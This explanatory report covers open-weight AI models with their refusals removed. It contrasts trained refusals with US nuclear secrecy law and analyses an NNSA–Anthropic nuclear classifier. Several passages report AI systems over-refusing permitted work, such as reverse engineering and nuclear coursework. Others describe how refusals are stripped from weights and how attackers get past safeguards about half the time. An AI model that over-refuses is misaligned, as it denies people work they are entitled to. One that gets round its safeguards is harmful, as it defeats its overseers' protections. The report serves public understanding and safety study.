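# Open-weight AI models without safety refusals: misuse concerns and the reach of legal limits

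## What is the difference between a model that refuses and a law that forbids?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change such a model. Before release, developers train most chatbots to refuse certain requests, and some people change open-weight models to remove these refusals. A model that has lost its refusals, or never had any, is an unrestricted model.

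In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of unrestricted models, and one came away warning of weapons of mass destruction, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR. The explanations that chatbots decline to give are often legal, though public discussion often assumes they are not. A refusal is a behaviour that a company trained into software, while a law is a rule that a state enforces against people. The two overlap in places, but each covers a good deal that the other does not.

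### Weights and local models

A language model is a network of simple computing units, and each weight is a number that sets the strength of one connection between two units. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output, and the final weights are stored in a file. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The smaller model has about 21 billion weights, takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have. The larger one has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip.

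Users of a closed model never hold its weights. They send prompts to a service that the developer or a partner runs, and it sends back answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes release options ranging from models that no outsider can access to releases that include the training data and code. With most published models, the developer releases the weights, keeps the data and training code, and may attach licence conditions. That is why the review uses the term "open-weight" rather than the looser "open source".

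A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware, with no provider between user and model. Setting one up has become easy. Hunt (2026), in *As a relative AI novice, I set up free local AI*, had one working on a laptop in about five minutes. Open-weight models can also run on a provider's servers. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, describes a commercial host that runs them inside protected hardware meant to keep even the host from reading the conversations. The same host offers a version of one model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so an unrestricted model can also have a provider.

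### How a model gains knowledge and then refusals

A model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, its first and longest training stage. Over weeks or months, developers train it on enormous amounts of text, from which it learns patterns of language and many facts. If the text includes physics textbooks, for example, the model's weights will encode some of their physics. The result of this stage is called a base model. OpenAI pre-trained its two open-weight models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, after filtering out some hazardous material, chiefly on biosecurity. The larger model took 2.1 million hours of chip time.

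Post-training comes next and is much cheaper. Developers show the base model examples of good answers, then let it produce answers of its own and reward the better ones, a method called reinforcement learning. Refusals enter here. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI does it:

1. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as illicit behaviour or privacy, and each category has a written policy.
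2. A model receives the prompt together with the policy and an instruction to consult it. The developers record its reasoning and its answer.
3. A second model acts as judge and throws out the unsafe answers.
4. The developers train the new model on the original prompt, now without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answer. It learns to respond as though the policy were in front of it.
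5. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the behaviour. In the older version of the method, the reward depended on whether the model had correctly refused.

Yuan and colleagues replaced that last step in GPT-5. Their newer method scores an answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product *h* × *s*. An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets zero reward however useful it is, and a safe answer that helps nobody gets almost none. The model is therefore rewarded most for helping as far as the policy allows, which may mean giving a general overview instead of detailed instructions, or refusing and pointing to something useful. On roughly 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the company found that this method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on plainly malicious ones about the same.

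Neither recipe includes a step aimed at deleting facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how a base model and its post-trained version, both from Meta's Llama family, handle facts internally. They gave the models pairs of true and false statements, for example about which country a city is in, and copied pieces of the model's internal state from the true case into the false one. If a copied piece flipped the verdict from "false" to "true", that location evidently mattered for the fact. The resulting maps for the two versions were almost identical, with correlations of 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, but the internal pattern associated with refusing differed. These were small models and very simple facts, so the experiment does not settle whether the same is true of a frontier system. Drawing on a wider literature, Casper, O'Brien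 and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training and that it is hard to remove afterwards.

Saying "I don't know" and saying "I won't say" are separate behaviours in a model, even if both look like refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models in both behaviours, one after the other, and found that the order mattered. Models trained to say "I don't know" first kept their general ability and showed both behaviours. Models trained on safety refusals first refused harmful requests at a high rate but also answered far fewer ordinary factual questions correctly. The researchers suspect that the safety training suppressed answering in general rather than erasing the facts.

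Some developers try to erase knowledge from a finished model, but erasure is hard to tell from suppression, because a model that has merely stopped giving an answer can pass the same test as one that has lost the knowledge. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) therefore retrains the model after the attempted erasure and checks whether its scores on hazardous biology and hacking questions rise again.

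### Four limits on an answer

A trained refusal is only one of several barriers that can keep a user from getting an answer. On a hosted service, the provider usually adds filters and monitoring. A classifier, a separate program that labels a conversation as acceptable or concerning, can check both the prompt and the answer, and the provider can keep records and cut off a customer. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "defence-in-depth": every layer has holes, and the hope is that the holes do not line up. Two further barriers are the law and the terms of use, the conditions that a user accepts by opening an account or downloading a model.

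| Limit | Closed model on a hosted service | Local model as released | Local model without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present until someone alters the weights | Gone |
| Provider's filters and monitoring | Present | Absent unless the user installs them | Absent unless the user installs them |
| Terms of use | The provider can suspend the account | Any licence terms apply, but nobody is watching | Any licence terms apply, but nobody is watching |
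| Law | Applies | Applies | Applies |

A model loses the most protection when it moves to the user's own machine, even before anyone alters its refusals. OpenAI warns in its model card that some businesses using its open-weight models will have to build extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who has the model can trivially switch the filter off.

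Terms of use still apply after a model is downloaded, but they are harder to enforce. OpenAI's two models come with a standard open-source licence and a usage policy. A user who ignores the policy is still in breach of it, but is hard to find. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a safety checklist for developers to publish with their models. The checklist includes a warning that no technical mechanism exists to enforce usage constraints.

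The law is the only row in the table that is the same in every column. But it is harder to enforce when a model runs locally, because the model need not leave any trace outside that computer, whereas a hosted service may hold records that investigators can request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

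### Refusals and laws, point by point

A refusal constrains only one copy of a model. It places no duty on the user, who can try another model or go to a library. A law binds people and organisations, including the user and sometimes the developer or the website that distributes the weights, but the model itself cannot be prosecuted.

A refusal takes effect before the model produces an answer, so there is nothing to read, copy or pass on. A law usually takes effect afterwards, through an investigation, a prosecution or a lawsuit. Before that, it works mostly by deterrence. Some laws do apply earlier, such as rules that require a licence before certain information may leave a country, but even these rely on the threat of penalties and cannot stop a model from producing the text.

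Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan and colleagues put two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics to o3, an earlier OpenAI model with conventional refusal training. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly blunter. Laws can also depend on intent, on what a person did, or on the category of information involved. But a court can call witnesses and look at what the person bought, whereas a model typically has little more evidence than the text of the conversation.

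Models and laws can both block what is harmless and miss what is harmful. A model may decline a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. One suspected cause is that models learn to associate refusal with single words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests this directly, using five versions of a training set of 256 harmful requests. Each version attaches explicit refusals only to requests containing one chosen word, such as "kill" or "shoot", and the resulting models are then tested on harmless questions containing the same words. Models also fail to refuse when they should. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. The law misses whatever nobody detects, and a vague statute can frighten people out of saying things that are lawful. But the law has a procedure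 for dealing with its mistakes, because a defendant gets a hearing and can appeal, while a user facing a refusal can reword the question or go elsewhere.

Laws and refusals differ in who can remove them. Only a legislature or a court can undo a law. With a closed model, only the developer can retrain the refusals away, although users may find ways around them. With an open-weight model, anyone can do it. Michigan Public reports that new software has turned what used to be expert work into something that may take a few minutes; thousands of altered models are already in circulation. The developer also can't take back an open-weight release. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, the company restored the previous version for everyone. It can't do that for its larger open-weight model, which people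 were downloading more than three million times a month.

### One question, three routes

Someone who types "explain how nuclear fission works" is asking for school physics. A neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium-235, and the nucleus splits into two lighter ones, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei.

On a hosted service, a harmless question containing the word "nuclear" goes to the provider's servers, where a classifier may screen it. The model identifies the request as harmless and answers in full. The provider may then run a second check and may store the exchange. Any error here will be a false alarm, because some safeguards screen for nuclear topics and a badly tuned filter might flag the word itself.

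When a user runs an ordinary model locally, the question never leaves the computer. The refusal training is still in the weights, but this request does not trigger it, so the user gets much the same explanation, though it may be a little worse. On a test of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model scored 71.5 per cent and the larger one 80.1 per cent. The company attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge questions to its size.

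The unrestricted model also explains fission, using the same stored knowledge. Removing refusals does not teach a model any physics, and the user would notice no difference for this question. The legal position is also the same for all three routes, because the person asks for textbook science each time and no rule about secret information depends on whether the software would refuse a different request. The routes differ in who could have stopped the exchange and who knows that it took place.

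### Why people want local or less restrictive models

Most of the reasons are mundane. Hunt liked having no subscription or usage limits, keeping chats off a company's servers and not needing an internet connection. Privacy matters more to people who handle other people's secrets, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control over sensitive data among the main benefits of open weights. It also mentions adapting models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Researchers want the weights because they can examine and alter a downloaded model in ways that a closed service does not permit. Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier.

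Refusals get in the way most often in security work. People who defend computer systems need to study attacks, and their questions can look just like an attacker's. Lee recommends a model without cyber safeguards for this work, but adds that ordinary open-weight models rarely block it. A terrorism researcher told NPR that police may use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, reports that in autumn 2026 people were using hosted AI tools to take apart the software in devices they owned, for instance to remove advertising from a smart television or revive a gadget its maker had abandoned. Anthropic's coding tool began refusing these requests. OpenAI restricted some accounts, and one user who had worked on Samsung televisions reported a ban for "cyber abuse". An OpenAI engineer then wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and that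 the company had no rule against reverse engineering. If so, OpenAI's safeguards had blocked something its own terms allowed. Koebler expects this hobby to move to local and unrestricted models, which would put it out of reach for many people who could use it.

Some users object to refusals on principle. The developer of one program that removes them told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate".

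## Which questions about nuclear physics do models refuse?

Most chatbots will explain nuclear physics to anyone who asks. Developers want them to help with coursework on reactors or an essay on the Cold War, but to decline requests that would help someone build a bomb. This is difficult because reactors and weapons rely on the same principles, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out. Developers therefore have to decide which parts of the science their models should explain, often without knowing which parts governments consider dangerous.

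### Four kinds of question

Nuclear questions fall roughly into four kinds: textbook physics; reactors, medicine and energy; the history, policy and effects of nuclear weapons; and weapon development.

A typical textbook question is why fission releases so much energy. Physicists measure the energy released by a single atom in electronvolts, each the energy an electron gains when it crosses a potential difference of one volt. Burning a carbon atom releases about 4 electronvolts, and most chemical reactions also release a few. Splitting a uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 million, roughly 50 million times as much as burning the carbon atom. A uranium atom is about twenty times as heavy as a carbon atom, so fission releases around 2.5 million times as much energy per kilogram.

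The gap exists because a chemical reaction rearranges only the outer electrons of atoms, while fission rearranges the nucleus, where much stronger forces act. Taking a uranium-235 nucleus completely apart would require about 7.6 million electronvolts for each of its 235 protons and neutrons, compared with about 8.5 million for the medium-sized nuclei that fission produces. Fission therefore releases about 0.9 million electronvolts per proton or neutron, or a little over 200 million in total. Introductory textbooks include this calculation, so a model that refused to do it would be malfunctioning.

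People also ask more practical questions about reactors, medicine and energy, such as how control rods slow a chain reaction, why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down, or how doctors use radioactive tracers. Some of these topics have military uses. Uranium enrichment, for instance, produces both fuel for power stations and material for weapons, so a model may reasonably explain the principle but decline to give engineering details.

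Questions about the history, policy and effects of nuclear weapons cover the Manhattan Project, arms-control treaties, deterrence and what fallout does to people. They mention nuclear weapons outright, so a crude word filter would catch them first. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a test of how leading models respond to nuclear-policy questions. The company built the test with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Such a test would be of little use if models routinely refused to answer.

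Developers intend their models to refuse to help with weapon development, which means designing, producing or obtaining a nuclear weapon. These limits may differ from the legal ones, which in the United States depend on a category of secret information called Restricted Data.

Some worrying requests involve no physics. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) describes workshops that the Forum, an industry body for AI developers, held in 2025 with a disarmament centre in Vienna. The nuclear security experts who attended considered theft of nuclear material and sabotage of a facility the most severe outcomes. They worried that a model might combine scattered public information about a particular site. They also found it harder than in biology or chemistry to identify specialist knowledge harmful by itself, partly because they saw access to material, rather than knowledge, as the main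 obstacle. By that reasoning, a question about how a particular plant is guarded could deserve more suspicion than one about reactor equations.

### What developers can test without secrets

Companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they measure, and system cards, which report the results for a particular model. These documents show how much a company knows about what its models could do with a nuclear request, but they don't list forbidden questions.

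In early 2025, OpenAI published a system card for deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. The company had given the model two nuclear tests. One had 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The other had harder questions that required expert knowledge, including practical know-how that people seldom write down. OpenAI concluded that the tool could not meaningfully assist in developing a nuclear or radiological weapon. But OpenAI had used no classified information or Restricted Data, and it warned that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in the process. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the involvement of the US Department of Energy.

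That is a serious limitation, because a tester without classified knowledge may not know which steps are hard. A model's score on public questions could therefore overstate or understate how much it would help a weapons programme with those steps.

OpenAI then focused less on nuclear weapons in its testing. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological risks as a "research category", an area that could lead to severe harm but does not yet meet the company's criteria for regular tracking. The capability tests in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not nuclear weapons.

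OpenAI explains its current position in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework includes nuclear threats among the risks it addresses, but OpenAI says that it builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical ones. The tier for models that can help a novice create a known threat refers only to those two. According to OpenAI, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". In early 2025 the company mentioned the lack of classified information as a caveat to a test result. It now gives that lack, along with the physical difficulty of building a weapon, as a reason for concentrating on other threats.

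Similarly, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets weapons thresholds for chemical and biological weapons only. An earlier version had a threshold, added in March 2025, for models that could substantially help a state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic does cover nuclear and radiological threats in a separate framework that it publishes to comply with Californian law.

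A company that has not set a threshold can still train its models to refuse weapons questions or install a filter to block them. A threshold determines when a company must add protections as a model becomes more capable.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has from the start paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm that existing chatbots do, including through ordinary errors. She is criticizing the company's safety policy in general, but her objection applies with some force to nuclear questions, because wrongly refusing to answer a student is an ordinary error, while a chatbot-assisted bomb is still hypothetical.

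The Frontier Model Forum considers secrecy a problem for the whole industry because, without realistic information about threats, developers struggle to work out how harm might occur, design tests and decide how much risk is too much. It wants shared tests that avoid classified material, and suggests starting with the security of nuclear sites, where outsiders can make more progress than on weapon design. Another approach is to bring in people who already have access to the secrets.

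### How Anthropic and the US government built a nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a presidential memorandum that October called for more work of this kind, asking the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

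In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the partners had built a classifier for nuclear conversations. It described the work in roughly these steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, which means that they deliberately tried to draw dangerous answers out of them.
2. The agency used what it had learned to draw up a list of risk indicators. These separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the contents with Anthropic.
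3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which it compares to an email spam filter.
4. The company generated synthetic test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, using examples from NNSA. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
5. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The company then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.
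6. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of real Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

NNSA and Anthropic used synthetic prompts to check the classifier together, because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations.

But the prompts and the classifier both drew on NNSA's expertise, so a good score shows that the classifier has learned to apply the agency's indicators. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier would catch dangerous requests that the indicators don't cover, or requests disguised in ways the red teamers never tried.

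### What the test results mean

The classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the concerning synthetic prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These three figures reveal what the test set looked like. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier labelled 94.8 per cent of those correctly, and all of the rest, so:

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

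Solving this gives *p* = 0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73, so about 73 per cent of the test prompts were concerning. The share in real traffic is far lower, because people mostly ask about other things, and Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare.

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning, and the classifier missed about 11 of them. It flagged none of the roughly 80 harmless prompts, which is encouraging, but its true rate of false alarms could still plausibly be nearly 4 per cent. This estimate uses a standard rule of thumb: when an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. The limit applies to harmless prompts like those in the test, and requests on unrelated topics, such as cooking, should be much easier to classify. Still, the test is too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational,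 medical or research discussions.

Even a tiny false alarm rate matters when concerning conversations are very rare. Suppose that 10 conversations in every million are concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would catch 9 or 10 of the concerning ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be a real concern. The table shows the results for lower false alarm rates, with the other assumptions unchanged. Its last column uses the rule of thumb to estimate how many harmless conversations the classifier would have to be tested on, without a false alarm, to support each rate.

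| Assumed false-positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are real concerns | Harmless test conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 49% | 300,000 |

The classifier is still useful, because reviewing 1,000 flagged conversations is far easier than reading a million. But a flag is only a reason to look more closely, and a provider that blocked every flagged conversation could be turning away about a hundred innocent users for each one it had reason to stop.

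### False alarms in real use

Anthropic soon ran into this problem in practice. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons back in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic resolved these cases with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that people were discussing current affairs. The false alarms came from discussions of history, policy and effects, where harmless questions use much of the same vocabulary as dangerous ones.

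The classifier also correctly flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's red teamers entered during their routine work, unaware that it was running. This was a fairer trial than the synthetic test, because nobody had written the prompts with this classifier in mind. But the red teamers made their prompts concerning on purpose, and a real offender would have good reason to hide their intent. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be difficult to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone trying to learn how to build a bomb.

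The partnership was later caught up in a political dispute. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on military use of its models, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology. Salem (2026) reported in March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. A classifier can keep running without the government's help, but if the review ended the collaboration, nobody with access to the secrets would be updating the indicators.

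Anthropic offered to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA. A company that hosts open-weight models on its own servers could build one too. A classifier would make little difference for models run locally, because it runs on the provider's service and is not part of the downloaded weights.

### When models refuse legitimate science

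If a monitor wrongly flags a conversation, the model can still answer while the provider reviews it, so the user may be unaffected. An unnecessary refusal is more visible because the user gets no proper answer. Anthropic gives nuclear engineering coursework as an example of what an overcautious system might refuse.

Most of the available measurements come from biology, which developers test much more heavily than nuclear physics. OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking with multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how involved in creating a biological threat, on which experts reached a consensus score of 80 per cent. The model, like two of its predecessors, beat that score if every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer counted as a success, and fell short of it otherwise. Refusals were therefore common enough to change whether the model appeared better or worse than the experts. The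 result does not give a rate of over-refusal, though, because the questions were sensitive and OpenAI may have wanted the model to refuse them.

Anthropic had the same problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as having no safeguards. Refusals lowered the model's scores on several biology tests, so the company reported results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, whose safeguards against harmful answers it had removed. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or dual-use (having both peaceful and harmful applications). A model can evidently still refuse some requests when its developer does not want it to.

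Companies sometimes adopt safeguards knowing that some legitimate researchers will lose access. Anthropic applies extra safeguards to Mythos 5.1 that restrict dual-use research biology, even though it concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. It lets some trusted users apply for exemptions from its classifiers. A university virologist may be able to get one, but this option is less helpful to a curious teenager or a retired engineer.

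Developers say they are reducing needless refusals, though they tend to publish fewer numbers on these than on harmful answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is safer on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones than its predecessor, but doesn't say by how much. Anthropic has been less confident about Claude Fable 5, the version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company warned that these safeguards are imperfect and could wrongly interfere with the model's work.

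It is much less clear how often models refuse harmless nuclear questions. If single words can set off a refusal, mistaken refusals seem likely, because nuclear physics students can hardly avoid writing "nuclear", "bombard" or "critical mass".

A model may also refuse a question about enrichment from one user and answer it for another. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can have it refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This kind of adjustment is possible only on a hosted service.

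## Which nuclear information does the law restrict?

The main US law on nuclear information is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines a category of secret information, called Restricted Data, so broadly that the definition alone would cover much of a course in reactor engineering. The government has since declassified most of that science. It mainly still keeps secret the details of weapons, how countries make the material for them, and military reactors.

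### What counts as Restricted Data

The definition is in section 2014(y) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

1. the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
3. the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

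The definition ends with an exception for data that the government has declassified or otherwise removed from the category.

Some of the Act's other definitions broaden the first subject. "Design" includes research data as well as blueprints, and "research and development" includes theoretical analysis, so a calculation on paper can be Restricted Data even if nobody has built anything. But a missile that carries a warhead is not part of the "atomic weapon" if the two are separable.

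The third subject includes more ordinary science than the others. Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, so "all data" about producing energy from it would include how control rods work. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* traces this breadth to the original 1946 Act. An early draft would have restricted only technical information and left the related basic science free. But legislators found the two hard to separate, and news of Soviet spying had alarmed them, so they restricted nearly all atomic energy information.

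### Why textbook physics is free

Textbook physics and most reactor science are unrestricted because of the exception. Under section 2162 of the U.S. Code, the government must decide from time to time which Restricted Data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security" and declassify it. The Department of Energy now has this job, which the Act originally gave to the Atomic Energy Commission. For data mainly about the military use of weapons, the department decides jointly with the Department of Defense, and the president settles any disagreement.

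The words "undue risk" in the 1954 Act were an important change because they let officials accept a small risk for a good reason. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could release information only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defence, and almost any nuclear fact might affect it a little. Quist links the change to nuclear power. American companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology with friendly countries. Both would have been very difficult if reactor science had stayed secret. Congress also added "industrial progress" and "public understanding" to the Act's reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge.

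The Code of Federal Regulations' *What are the classification and declassification presumptions?* shows roughly where the line now runs. It lists 14 areas that officials presume to be unclassified and six that they presume to be Restricted Data. These are starting points, and officials can depart from them in a particular case, but they are enough to place the four kinds of nuclear question:

- Textbook physics is free, because basic science, including theoretical and experimental physics, comes first on the unclassified list.
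- Most questions about reactors, medicine and energy are free too, though the presumption for civilian reactors leaves out enrichment technology, and special features of naval reactors are on the restricted list.
- The history, policy and general effects of nuclear weapons are open to discussion, but the deployment or exact yield of a particular weapon may be secret.
- Weapon development is where most of the restricted areas lie, including detailed designs and the critical steps in producing nuclear material.

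The law can restrict some information about a topic and not the rest. A general description of how a country produces nuclear material, including the theory behind the process, is presumptively unclassified, but details of the critical steps are not. A chatbot that explains the principle of enrichment but declines to give engineering details therefore makes much the same distinction as the regulation.

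The department can change these lists without new legislation. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out a rule that would make all the classification regulations expire after five years unless the department renewed them. As the title of Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) indicates, the department then withdrew that rule, but it is pursuing a nearly identical proposal through the ordinary procedure. If the lists did lapse, the three-part definition would still be law, but the public would have much less guidance on what it no longer covers.

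Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), leaked Restricted Data stays restricted, although officials will consider declassifying it if the leak is credible enough. People with access to the secrets must not comment on whether the leaked information is accurate or classified, because confirming it could do more damage than the leak. Someone who comes across an alleged bomb secret online is therefore unlikely to find an insider who will say whether it is real.

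### The offences

The Act has separate offences for passing on Restricted Data (section 2274), acquiring it (section 2275) and disclosing it as an insider (section 2277). The table summarises these sections of the U.S. Code.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data, 2274(a) | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
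| Communicating Restricted Data, 2274(b) | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that someone will use it to do either of those things | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data, 2275 | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person, 2277 | Present and former federal employees, members of the armed forces, contractors, licensees and their staff; also anyone who conspires with them | Knowingly communicating it, with at least reason to believe that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

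A curious reader who comes across Restricted Data does not commit the offence of acquiring it, because that offence requires an intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Passing the data on is riskier, because under section 2274(b) prosecutors need only show that the person had reason to believe it would be used for either purpose. An advantage to "any foreign nation" is enough, even a friendly one.

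Insiders can break the law without intending harm. An engineer at a weapons laboratory who tells a trusted friend something secret to settle an argument could be guilty under section 2277, though the penalty is only a fine. If the engineer meant to help a foreign government, prosecutors could use section 2274 instead. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges for communicating or acquiring Restricted Data, and other laws, such as espionage laws, can also apply.

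If the department believes that someone is about to violate the Act, section 2280 of the U.S. Code also lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction forbidding it. This may matter more to a publisher than the criminal penalties, because a judge can stop an article without a jury considering the author's intentions.

### Born secret

Most classified information in the United States becomes secret when an official decides it needs protection. Information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without any such decision and no matter who produces it. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified". The Atomic Energy Act doesn't use either phrase, and it never expressly calls Restricted Data classified. Lawyers infer the doctrine from the Act's provisions for declassifying such data.

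Under the doctrine, a physicist outside government with no clearance may lawfully work out information that falls within the definition, but the Act restricts whom she can tell. Quist points out that she might not be allowed to keep her own result.

The department's regulations are milder than this. They treat new information as Restricted Data until an official reviews it, but the official can classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. The official must consider, among other things, whether the information would help terrorists or hostile states, whether it would benefit public debate, and whether it is so well known that classifying it would discredit the classification system. If there is significant doubt, the official cannot classify it. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that a private person produced, and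 only in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details.

The regulations are certainly more lenient toward the physicist, but they may not be consistent with the Act. Quist, discussing an earlier version of the regulations, argues that if information is born secret, an official can decide only whether to release it, not whether to classify it. He questions whether the Act lets the department give people the benefit of the doubt in this way.

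For decades, private parties mostly complied with government requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote for *Scientific American*. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges, and they did. The Secretary of Energy made the first formal decision under the rule on private information in 2001, classifying details of a laser method for separating isotopes. Because people complied, courts had little opportunity to consider whether the doctrine was constitutional.

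### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, resisted government pressure not to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished the article in February 1979. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how he built it from publicly available information and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He and his editors believed that secrecy about nuclear weapons gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of a debate they had a right to join.

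The government learned of the article from the magazine, whose managing editor sent the Energy Department a copy in late February and asked it to check the technical accuracy. According to the trial judge's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine replied that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and Warren temporarily blocked publication the next day.

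The magazine argued that a diligent researcher could find everything Morland had revealed. The government replied that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. It also made the broader argument that even public facts could become restricted if a writer had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them in a way that threatened the country. Similarly, a list of a bank's doors and a list of its guards' shifts would each tell a burglar little, but together they would tell him much more.

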